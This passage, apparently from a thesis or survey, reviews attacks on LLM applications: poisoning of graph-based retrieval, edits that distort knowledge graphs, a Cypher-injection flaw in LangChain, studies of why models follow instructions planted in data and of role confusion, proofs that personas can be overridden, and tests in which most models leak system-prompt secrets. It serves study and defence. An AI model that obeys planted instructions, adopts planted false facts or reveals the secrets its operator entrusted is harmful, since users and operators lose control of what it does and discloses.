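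Chen and colleagues' attack, KEPo, presents a false claim as the latest development of a true one. This ties the claim to facts already in the graph and encourages the answering model to treat it as current. KEPo succeeded 72.2% of the time on average in GraphRAG's local search and 31.7% in global search. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to global search ranking whole communities, where a little planted text can rarely outweigh everything else. On ordinary RAG, KEPo succeeded 79.8% of the time, about the same as the older attacks. An attack designed for graphs therefore regained much of the effectiveness that older attacks lost on them, but the graph still gave some protection, particularly in global search.

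Scoring can also miss claims of this kind. In a small test, Yingyan He planted fake notices of amendments to three building rules and collected 18 answers. Every answer presented the false value as current. The scoring still counted ten of them as correct and none as a successful attack, because they also mentioned the true value as the older rule.

A false relation that reaches the prompt does not always change the answer. *RAG Safety* (2025) studied systems that use a ready-made knowledge graph to which an attacker has added false facts. On one benchmark of complex questions, SubgraphRAG adopted the false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. False answers that did appear in a response usually made up most of it.

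### Damage from a few changed words

The attacks above add text, but an attacker could also edit a few words of documents already in the collection, as someone might on Wikipedia. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what such edits could do.

The broader attack changed 60 of the 134,072 words in a text taken from Wikipedia, or less than 0.05%. Accuracy on questions about the text fell from 95% to 50% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. An older method that swaps words for synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems.

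The edits worked by interfering with the merging step, in which the software has to recognise that "the Harbour Museum", "the museum" and "it" refer to the same place. If it fails, the graph has two museums, one with opening hours and the other with a way into the lighthouse, and the system can no longer connect the two facts. No sentence needs to be false for this to happen. In the Wikipedia text, the number of entities fell only slightly, from 347 to 327, but only 28% of the original relations survived.

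These results come from a small test. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, so the fall from 95% to 50% amounts to roughly ten more wrong answers. They also don't report how much the graph changes when the software rebuilds it from unedited text. Models don't extract exactly the same relations each time, so some of the losses may be due to ordinary variation.

A second attack in the same study targeted particular questions and succeeded on about 91% of them across three documents, changing an average of 155 to 334 words per document. Chen and colleagues left both attacks out of their comparison because they thought the attacker would need full access to the database. *LogicPoison* (2026) nevertheless reports similar damage from swapping entities within existing text, which cut the links that multi-hop answers depend on.

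### False facts and instructions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns false facts. It shows that a planted opening time can reach the answer, but not that a planted command can make the assistant do something.

Commands may do worse. Chen and colleagues argue that a typical injected command contains no meaningful entities or relations, so the extracting model has nothing to record and the command never enters the graph. They tested conventional attacks, including prompt injection, on ordinary RAG and on GraphRAG, and found that the attacks performed poorly on GraphRAG. This is the most direct test of instructions in the research on graphs, but it is limited. The comparison was preliminary to their main experiments, and their example is a bare command unrelated to the rest of the collection. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary search rarely retrieves bare commands either.

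Relying on extraction as a filter would be unwise. Local search can add original passages to the prompt along with the graph, so a command that extraction drops may still reach the model in its original wording. The building amendment also shows that distinctive phrases can survive extraction, although those phrases stated facts rather than commands. The extracting model is also an LLM reading strangers' text, and like any other LLM, it does not separate data from instructions. None of these studies tested whether a planted instruction could change what it extracts.

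### Defences for graphs

Several defences that look sensible for ordinary RAG do little when the system retrieves from a knowledge graph. Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rate of Liang and colleagues' attack by at most 2.9 percentage points, because a reworded question still leads to the same entities. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Generating three answers and checking whether their reasoning agreed stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medicine questions and did not help with cyber-security. Filtering by perplexity was no better than guessing when GPT-4o had written the planted text. When a smaller model had written it, a filter that caught 80% of the planted text also flagged 60% of the genuine text.

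Other teams had similar results. Chen and colleagues tried rewording questions, telling the model to ignore retrieved instructions, and scanning for suspicious text. On one question set, these defences lowered KEPo's success rate from 41.6% to between 41.0% and 41.5%. Two of them look for or guard against commands, but KEPo's injected text contains only claims. Wen and colleagues tested three detectors on edited passages. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of edited passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were between 0.04 and 0.13 out of a perfect 1.

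RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then takes a vote. This method doesn't transfer easily to graphs because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a graph system's context mixes entities, relations, summaries and passages. Once the museum's description combines five pages, RobustRAG can't easily give each page a single vote.

Information about sources helped most. Liang and colleagues gave each text in the collection a trust score, five out of five if it was genuine and three if it was questionable. This lowered their attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. The labels were perfect because the researchers knew which texts they had planted, yet nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. A developer would have to judge thousands of sources without that knowledge.

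Yingyan He tested three defences separately and together. The source filter is the approved list described above. The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values. The answer check uses a second model to compare each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites, and withholds the answer if the evidence doesn't support it. The table shows the results for 72 questions under the graph attack.

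| Defence | Attack success | Refused to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

The full set of defences had the lowest attack success rate, largely because it refused to answer. The answer check never found an answer that contradicted its evidence, only answers it could not confirm. Used alone, it cut accuracy on unattacked questions from 90% to 15%. The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and most of the planted texts did not contradict a number listed there.

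The source filter was the only one of the three that stopped attacks and left the system useful, and it didn't need to judge whether any document was true. When attacks still succeeded against it, the answer cited no planted passages, which is consistent with the attacks working through the descriptions. The thesis therefore recommends approving documents before the software builds the graph. These results come from one system with one answering model and a small, well-defined set of official documents. An approved list would be much harder to maintain for a collection drawn from the open web.

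Graphs also make an attack harder to clean up. Deleting the false passage is no longer enough, because the claim may also be in entity descriptions and community summaries. Liang and colleagues note that GraphRAG needs complete re-indexing when the collection changes, so the town would have to rebuild its graph to be sure the blogger's opening time was gone.

### When the model writes the database query

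Some applications store their facts in a graph database and use a model to look them up. The user asks a question in ordinary language, the model translates it into the database's query language, and software runs the query and returns the result. This creates a different danger because the model's output is a command to the database. A query that should read a museum's opening time could instead change it or delete the museum's record.

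In October 2024, public databases listed a flaw of this kind as CVE-2024-8309. It affected GraphCypherQAChain, a component of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications. The component has a model write queries in Cypher, a graph database language. NIST's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* describes the flaw in version 0.2.5 as "SQL injection through prompt injection", although Cypher is a different language from SQL. According to the entry, an attacker could extract or alter data, delete all of it, or breach the separation between customers who share a database.

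Security organisations disagree sharply about how serious this flaw is. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) rates it 9.8 out of 10 (critical). OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), from an open vulnerability database, rates it 4.9 (medium), on the assumption that an attack is complex and needs local access. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low because LangChain had already told developers in its documentation to restrict the component's access rights, and because an attacker would need an application that accepts users' input. Both conditions depend on the developer. A public chatbot accepts input from anyone, and if its database account has full rights, the higher rating is more accurate.

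Red Hat's account emphasizes users' input, so it describes direct injection. Strangers could also attack the same component if an application let it write queries after reading web pages or reviews.

Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, don't fit this design because the model writes the command itself. The developer can instead limit what any query can do, for example by giving the component a read-only account limited to the records the current user may see. Such an account would stop anyone from deleting the museum's record, though the model could still fetch the wrong opening time. Where the questions are predictable, the developer can also write a few queries in advance and let the model supply only names and dates. Parameterised queries then work again, but the assistant can no longer answer questions that nobody planned for.

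## Why models follow instructions found in data

A planted instruction that reaches the prompt works only if the model acts on it. The way developers train models explains why a shop's assistant would follow an instruction in a review.

### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only to continue text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3 in 2020, which might respond to a request for the sum of one and one with another sum, as if continuing a worksheet. Users worked around this by writing prompts as a dialogue with a label for each speaker, which made an answer the most likely continuation. With ChatGPT, these labels became role tags that software inserts. Developers later added tags for tool results and for the private reasoning that some models write before they answer.

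Further training rewards the model for doing what people ask. The request can be almost anywhere in the prompt, and sometimes it is in a document, as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in an installation guide. A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's message couldn't do that task. Developers therefore try to teach models an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take priority over the user's, and the model follows instructions in text from tools and documents only when someone with authority tells it to.

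Role tags are supposed to show the model which rule applies. An attacker usually can't forge one, because the provider's software can break a tag typed into a message or review into ordinary characters. But even a genuine tag is only a few more tokens, with only as much influence as training has given it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that text from trusted and untrusted sources passes through the same layers, the successive steps of computation in the model.

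Training examples may give a model little reason to rely on tags rather than style to identify where text comes from. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag also sounds like a user, and text under a tool tag usually looks like a web page or a table of results. A model can do well on such examples by learning the tag, the style or some mixture of the two. Which one it learned matters only when the tag and the style don't match, as when a review returned by a tool contains a request that sounds like a user's.

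### A score for separating instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how differently a model treats the same text as an instruction and as data. They describe a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The tester takes a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, called a probe. The separation score is

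sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g(s, x + d) is the distribution of the model's answers when the probe is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the distribution when the probe is in the instructions. D measures how much the two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. If a model joined its two inputs into one text, both arrangements would produce the same text and the score would be zero.

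Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to judge whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score is based only on tests in which the model answers the probe when it is among the instructions. It is the share of those tests in which the model does not answer the probe when it is in the data.

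Suppose a tester runs five such tests and looks for the telltale word each time:

| Test | Probe among the instructions | Probe in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word appears | Word appears |
| 2 | Word appears | No word |
| 3 | Word appears | Word appears |
| 4 | No word | No word |
| 5 | Word appears | Word appears |

The model answered four of the five probes when they were given as instructions, so its utility score is 4/5, or 80%. It ignored the probe when it was given as data in only one of those four tests, so its separation score is 1/4, or 25%. Test 4 doesn't count towards separation because the model never answered that probe.

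The dataset has 9,160 tests. The nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored from 13.3% (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini) to 73.2% (Google's Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so of the probes it was able to answer, it answered about four in five when they were placed in the data. In the crow example, GPT-4 both judged the sentence and named the group of crows.

The probes were harmless, and none was written to disguise its source. In another example from Zverev and colleagues, which involved no attacker, a model acting as an email client had to summarise a message that included a request to confirm receipt. The model sent the confirmation, although its instructions told it not to act on requests in emails.

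The lowest scores probably make models look worse than they are. The models had no separate input for data, so the testers put the data in the user's message, where training rewards a model for following requests. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also generated much of the test material and still answered hundreds of misplaced probes. The best prompts helped the seven open models much less, raising their average from 37.5% to 52.6%. Additional training took that average to 95.5%, but the average utility score fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. (Other researchers have changed the model's architecture so that it marks data internally, and *ASIDE* (2025) uses the same score to test one such design.)

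### Reading the source from the style

The separation score measures a model's behavior, so it doesn't show why a model fails. The model may misidentify the source of the text, or it may identify it correctly and follow the instruction anyway. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of models to find out which, and they argue for the first explanation. They call it role confusion, meaning that a model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like, regardless of its role tag.

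As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which represents the token in its context. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call role probes, to predict the role tag from the hidden state. (These are unrelated to Zverev's probes, which are pieces of text.) For training data, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five different tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the words were the same under every tag, a classifier could only distinguish the versions by the tag's effect on the hidden state. With real conversations, it could have learned what users sound like and ignored the tags.

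For a hidden state h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The probe learns weights w_r and a constant b_r for each role, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token's "Userness" is its probability for the user role, and its "Toolness" is its probability for the tool role.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The assistant's replies still scored 92% on average for the assistant role when the researchers removed every tag, and scored the same when they put the whole conversation under a user tag. The probes had learned only from tags, yet they responded to the way the text was written. This suggests that the model represents a tag and the matching style in much the same way.

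The larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. It put text written by users under a tool tag, which is roughly where a command planted in a web page would appear.

| Model | Userness under a user tag | Userness under a tool tag | Toolness under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
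| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags determined the reading, the middle column would be close to zero. Assistant-style text was affected even less, and still scored 85% to 98% for the assistant role under a tool tag.

To test whether this reading predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text immediately around it came in 212 versions, some of which attributed the command to a source. The researchers measured the average Userness of the command itself, excluding the surrounding text. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

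The surrounding text could have affected success for other reasons, so they also compared versions that attributed the command to the same role. Userness still predicted success. In their statistical model, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The attributed role also had some separate effect, so the probe did not capture everything that affected success.

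In a separate test, text that imitated a model's own reasoning raised the average success rate of harmful requests across six OpenAI models from nearly zero to about 60%.

For system text, position mattered more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The probes gave it only about a 5% probability of being system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, the score fell quickly as the text went on. This may help explain why long system prompts lose authority and why users' instructions sometimes override them, which the next section covers. The researchers tested position only on gpt-oss-20b, and other models may behave differently because developers train them to handle system prompts in very different ways.

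### Whether the misreading causes the obedience

Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, independently replicated the study in 2026. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b, though not their exact size, and then asked whether the probes measure something the model acts on or something that merely accompanies it. To explain the difference, Mogford noted that a thermometer can show who has a fever, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient.

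Mogford tried to settle this by changing hidden states directly while leaving the text alone, using 16 harmful requests accompanied by text that imitated reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the direction the probe had learned barely changed the success rate. Pushing along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance barely changed it either, so the method was too weak for the first result to count against Ye and colleagues. A stronger method, which replaced the hidden states of a successful attack with those from a reworded version, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

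Charles Ye replied that the study never claimed the probe's direction was the cause. In the agent trials, the command stayed the same and only its surroundings changed. Any other factor explaining the results would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false claims about the source and affect compliance. Ye argues that such a factor would be the model's sense of role, or part of it. This argument is reasonable for the agent trials, which Mogford's interventions did not test. It is weaker for the imitated reasoning, because rewording a passage changes many things at once, as Ye acknowledges.

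Other research suggests that a direction that is good for reading a model's state can be poor for changing it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On a subset of four conflicts, the model followed the system 13% of the time. Pushing it along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 16%, while another direction, averaged from four separate classifiers, raised it to 53%. Mogford's failure to change behaviour with the probe's direction is therefore weak evidence against role confusion.

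A model can also obey a text that its hidden state marks as unusual. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, gave five open models the role of a company's customer service agent and attacked them through the user's message. In the model they studied most closely, a simple classifier could use the hidden state at any layer to tell attacks from ordinary questions at least 80% of the time. But replacing the hidden state with an average from cases where the model had resisted made almost no difference in the first half of the layers. In the last third, it turned compliance into resistance in 77% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

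This result doesn't contradict role confusion, because the classifier may have detected the wording of attacks rather than who wrote the text. The result also applies mainly to direct injection. When the instructions were in retrieved passages, the same kind of replacement changed the outcome 43% of the time, the same rate as a random replacement.

### Perceiving the source or remembering the attack

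Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injected command. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output, so it ignores any command there, however the attacker words it. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. In the shoe shop, a model with role perception would ignore any command in a review. A model that relied on memorisation would ignore a command to send customers' addresses to a stranger, but might well obey an unfamiliar one about delivery dates.

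They conclude that current defences rely on memorisation, and they warn that memorisation has a drawback even when it works. A model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files, without distinguishing who is asking, will also distrust such requests from the user. What an agent may do would then depend less on the user's authority and more on what the model judges suspicious.

The evidence offered for this conclusion is partly the probe results and partly a gap between two kinds of test. Models from late 2025 did almost perfectly on standard benchmarks, yet skilled people who kept adjusting their attacks succeeded nearly every time. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would any defence that fails occasionally, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A model might also resist an attack without identifying the author of the text or remembering a similar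 attack. If asked to summarise a page, for example, it might refuse to upload a file because uploading has nothing to do with the summary.

The probe results are more direct, but they come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the agent trials used only the smallest. The probes are also linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so they could miss the true source if a model stored it in a more complicated form. Ye and colleagues answer that tags, style and stated sources all affect the same measurement, and that this measurement predicts which attacks succeed. This is good evidence that the probes detect something important, but the models could still hold a second record of the source that the probes don't detect.

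Newer frontier models resist far more of these attacks, as a later section details. Ye and colleagues report that most leading closed models can now withstand attacks that imitate their reasoning. Ye suspects that heavy training on attacks has made these models trust every role less, including their own reasoning, without making them better at telling roles apart. The study did not test this. The role probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not publish for their closed models, so outsiders can't use the probes to find out why these models resist more.

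### Harmless instructions and larger models

Researchers can test for role perception without looking inside a model by using instructions that don't resemble attacks. A model that identifies the source of text should ignore a stray note in a document just as it ignores a malicious command, but remembering known attacks would be little help in recognizing that the note should be ignored. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from such notes. Each test gives the model one main task, such as translating a text or extracting the names in it. The text contains three leftover remarks that sound like instructions, perhaps an editor's comment about tone or a note asking for the output as a table. The model passes only if it does the main task, keeps the right format and ignores all three remarks.

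Larger models often did worse. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. These rates make the behaviour look worse than it is, because a model must ignore all three remarks to pass. A model that ignored each remark 72% of the time, independently of the others, would ignore all three in only about 37% of tests (0.72³). The small model also had to complete the main task to pass, so its higher rate did not come merely from failing to produce an answer.

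Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation. A small model tends to treat the whole text as material to process, while a larger one infers which parts are content and which are directions, and follows the directions. Zverev and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern among the 2024 models. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 separated instructions from data better than GPT-4 did. They suggested that smaller models struggle to do two tasks at once, so they skip the one placed in the data.

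Su and colleagues also looked for the cause in the probabilities that the Qwen3 models assigned to different answers. They divided the perplexity of a distracted answer by that of a correct one, so a higher ratio means that the distracted answer was harder for the model to predict, relative to the correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the one with 32 billion parameters. But all the distracted answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The ratio may be lower for larger Qwen3 models partly because their writing is more like that of the 235-billion-parameter model.

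Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. It lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, but raised the scores of three models, including the largest, that use only some of their parameters at a time. Su and colleagues could not tell whether this design or size explained the difference, because they had no equally large models that use all their parameters. Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the others, but none was fully robust.

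Size does not have the same effect in every model family. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions and compared how often they followed one when it was in the system prompt with how often they followed it when both were in the user's message. Moving the instruction to the system prompt made almost no difference for the smallest of three Gemma-4 models from Google, but it raised the rate by 45 percentage points for the largest, which has 31 billion parameters. The conflicts concerned matters such as format and tone, and resolving them is a different skill from ignoring instructions in a document. Still, the result shows that a larger model can take more account of where an instruction comes from.

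Training also changed the results when model size stayed the same. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for doing the main task and ignoring the remarks. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and the text were in the same message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on two general tests of following instructions also rose slightly. The training remarks came from the same generating process as the test remarks, so the gains may be smaller on documents written by people.

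## Why a persona set by a prompt can be overridden

A model that mistakes a stray remark in a document for an instruction can also stop following the instructions that define its persona. In the shoe shop example, other text in the context window can make the model less likely to use Robin's name and cheerful manner, or to follow the rule against promising refunds.

### What a persona instruction changes

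A persona instruction works by shifting the probabilities of the next tokens. Robin's system prompt makes "Robin" by far the most likely word after "My name is", and makes a friendly refusal the most likely reply to a demand for a refund.

The instruction does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set in training. If a fault left the system prompt out of a new conversation, the customer would get the provider's default assistant, which would have no information about Robin.

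A persona set by a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt influences the model more than the other text it reads. Training teaches models to give system prompts extra weight, but a rule in the system prompt, such as one about refunds, isn't stored anywhere protected, so later text can still override it.

### An example with two characters

Suppose the model could play only two characters. Robin follows the shop's rules, and Max promises customers whatever they want. The system prompt sets the odds at 99 to 1 for Robin. Then passages arrive that fit Max better, each one three times as likely to occur in a conversation with Max as in one with Robin. By the ordinary rule for updating odds, each passage divides Robin's odds by 3. After n passages,

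odds = 99 × (1/3)ⁿ and probability of Robin = odds / (1 + odds)

| Contrary passages | Odds for Robin | Probability of Robin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.41 to 1 | 29% |

The first two passages have little effect, but the next three make Max a more likely character than Robin. A developer who tried only one or two hostile messages would see the Robin persona persist and might wrongly conclude that it was secure.

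Text can also make Robin more likely. If the model answers with a friendly refusal that is three times as likely to come from Robin as from Max, Robin's odds triple again. But if the model slips and promises a refund, that promise becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for Max from then on.

Real models are more complicated than this because they can blend many characters, and one passage can change the effect of the next. Training can also reduce the factor of 3 for text that comes from users or documents.

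### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about a more general version of this example. They deal with behaviours such as politeness or agreeableness, and they connect their result to jailbreaks in which a user gets a model to play a malicious character. They write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two parts:

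P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. When the model reads a prompt s, the weights change to w₋ and w₊, where

w₋ / w₊ = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

This is the rule from the table, with P₋ in place of Max. A prompt that is much more likely under the ill-behaved part gives that part more weight.

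The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the weight α must be above zero, however small. Second, the two parts must stay distinguishable, which means each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than a fixed amount β on average, no matter how much text came before. Third, the ill-behaved part must average γ or lower after any prompt, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1, where γ is negative.

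Given these assumptions, for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

|s| = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With the numbers from the example (α = 0.01 and β = log 3, or about 1.1) and a margin of 0.1, this comes to about eight sentences. If the ill-behaved part starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, which makes it ten thousand times rarer, the length only doubles, to about sixteen sentences.

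A second theorem, which needs further assumptions, shows that when a developer puts a protective prompt first, the length of attacking text that guarantees misbehaviour grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. In an experiment with Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, a protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. A third theorem covers conversations, where guaranteeing misbehaviour takes more text from the user because the model's well-behaved replies make misbehaviour less likely, as Robin's refusals did.

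The theorem proves only that such prompts exist. An attacker would still have to find one, and the proof takes it from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues partly address this by proving that most prompts drawn from P₋ work if they are long enough. They also replaced P₋ with a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to be disagreeable, and a few sentences of its text made the original model disagreeable too. This shows that the prompts need not be rare or exact, at least for a mild fault in a 2023 model, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find for a serious behaviour in a recent one.

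The assumption about distinguishability matters more for defence. If a model treated a customer's words as no evidence about its own character, P₋(s)/P₊(s) would stay near 1 and the guarantee would no longer hold. In the two-character example, raising Robin's starting odds from 99 to 1 to a million to 1 increases the number of contrary passages Max needs to take the lead from five to 13. Cutting the factor from 3 to 1.1 at the original odds increases it to 49. Ordinary safety training may make distinguishability greater. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be about five times larger in the safety-trained Llama 2 than in the version before that training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

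### Conflicts between the developer and the user

Robin is told to give short answers, but a customer may ask for a long one. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how six models from 2024 handle such conflicts. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five, and answering in English or in French. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then repeated each test with the rules swapped, for 1,200 tests in total. A program checked which rule each answer followed.

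| Model | Followed a rule given alone | Followed the system's rule in a conflict | Same, with the system's rule stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

These figures are for short prompts. When the results are averaged over short and detailed prompts and three ways of arranging the messages, the models followed the system message's rule over the conflicting one between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time. The first column shows that the models could follow the rules, but they didn't treat the system message as having priority.

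In the other cases, the model did not always follow the user's rule. An answer that mixed English and French satisfied neither rule and counted as a failure. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its answers. Almost none of those answers followed the user's rule, but about half followed neither rule.

The models' own tendencies also affected the outcome of many conflicts. When both rules were in the user's message, all six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals and to write at least ten sentences rather than fewer than five. They differed on word counts, with Qwen strongly favouring short texts and the smaller Llama long ones. A persona instruction is probably easier to override when it goes against a model's tendencies.

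Clear labels helped more than placement in the system message. When Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and stated which took priority, Claude's rate rose from 20.3% to 76.8% and GPT-4o's from 47.0% to 71.4%. The statement worked about as well in the user's message as in the system message. Developers can use this technique, but so can anyone else who can add text to the prompt.

Formatting rules are easy to check, but they test only a narrow part of a persona. Geng and colleagues left role-playing characters, safety rules and longer conversations to later work. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic personas, building tests and training data from the prompts of chatbots published on OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat. Results improved considerably with training on realistic examples, and also with a method that runs the model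 with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Newer reasoning models improved unevenly, and the researchers concluded that no current technique made system prompts reliable. Developers have since trained models more heavily to rank instructions by source, and some recent models score close to perfect on tests of this, as the next section describes.

### Drift in long conversations

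A persona can also fade without an attack. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of the same model their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to answer only in French and the other to be joyful about everything. The 100 system prompts covered characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

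To measure drift, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French speaker, the program estimated how likely it was that the answer was in French. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. It also gradually took on the other speaker's instructions, so the French speaker became more joyful.

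Li and colleagues suggest a possible cause in the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attention weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share can shrink as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a context of 2,000. When Li and colleagues measured the share in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, it stayed almost level while the model was writing an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, rather than declining smoothly.

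They present this as a hypothesis, since the two declines could occur together without one causing the other. A method that boosts attention to the system prompt did make the instructions last longer than two alternatives did for the same loss of performance. The role probes of Ye and colleagues also fit the idea of fading, since they registered less of the system role as a system prompt went on. Fading attention would explain why the French disappears, but it doesn't by itself explain why the joy appears. The two-character example accounts for both, because every joyful message is evidence that this is a joyful conversation.

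These models are old, and later ones generally handle long conversations much better, so the speed of the drift may not apply to current models.

### Disclosure of what the prompt says to hide

Some system prompts contain material that the model has to keep from users, such as a discount code or the wording of the prompt itself. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested whether 363 models would keep such a secret. The models were offered by OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code out through ordinary user messages. The attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

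The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 could not be tested with text, so the success rate among the other 346 was 86%. The 50 models that did not reveal the code included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, all among the strongest available when the researchers finalized their list in October 2026.

The results for Anthropic's Opus line suggest rapid progress. All five versions on the list from 4.1 to 4.8 revealed the code, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did not. Once only the last models remained, the agent succeeded just once more in over 2,700 further conversations.

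However, a first set of prepared techniques succeeded on most of the models (234), nearly always with a single message. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is open to the objection that it doesn't establish how hard the right prompt is to find, but for most models on the market in late 2026, finding one was easy.

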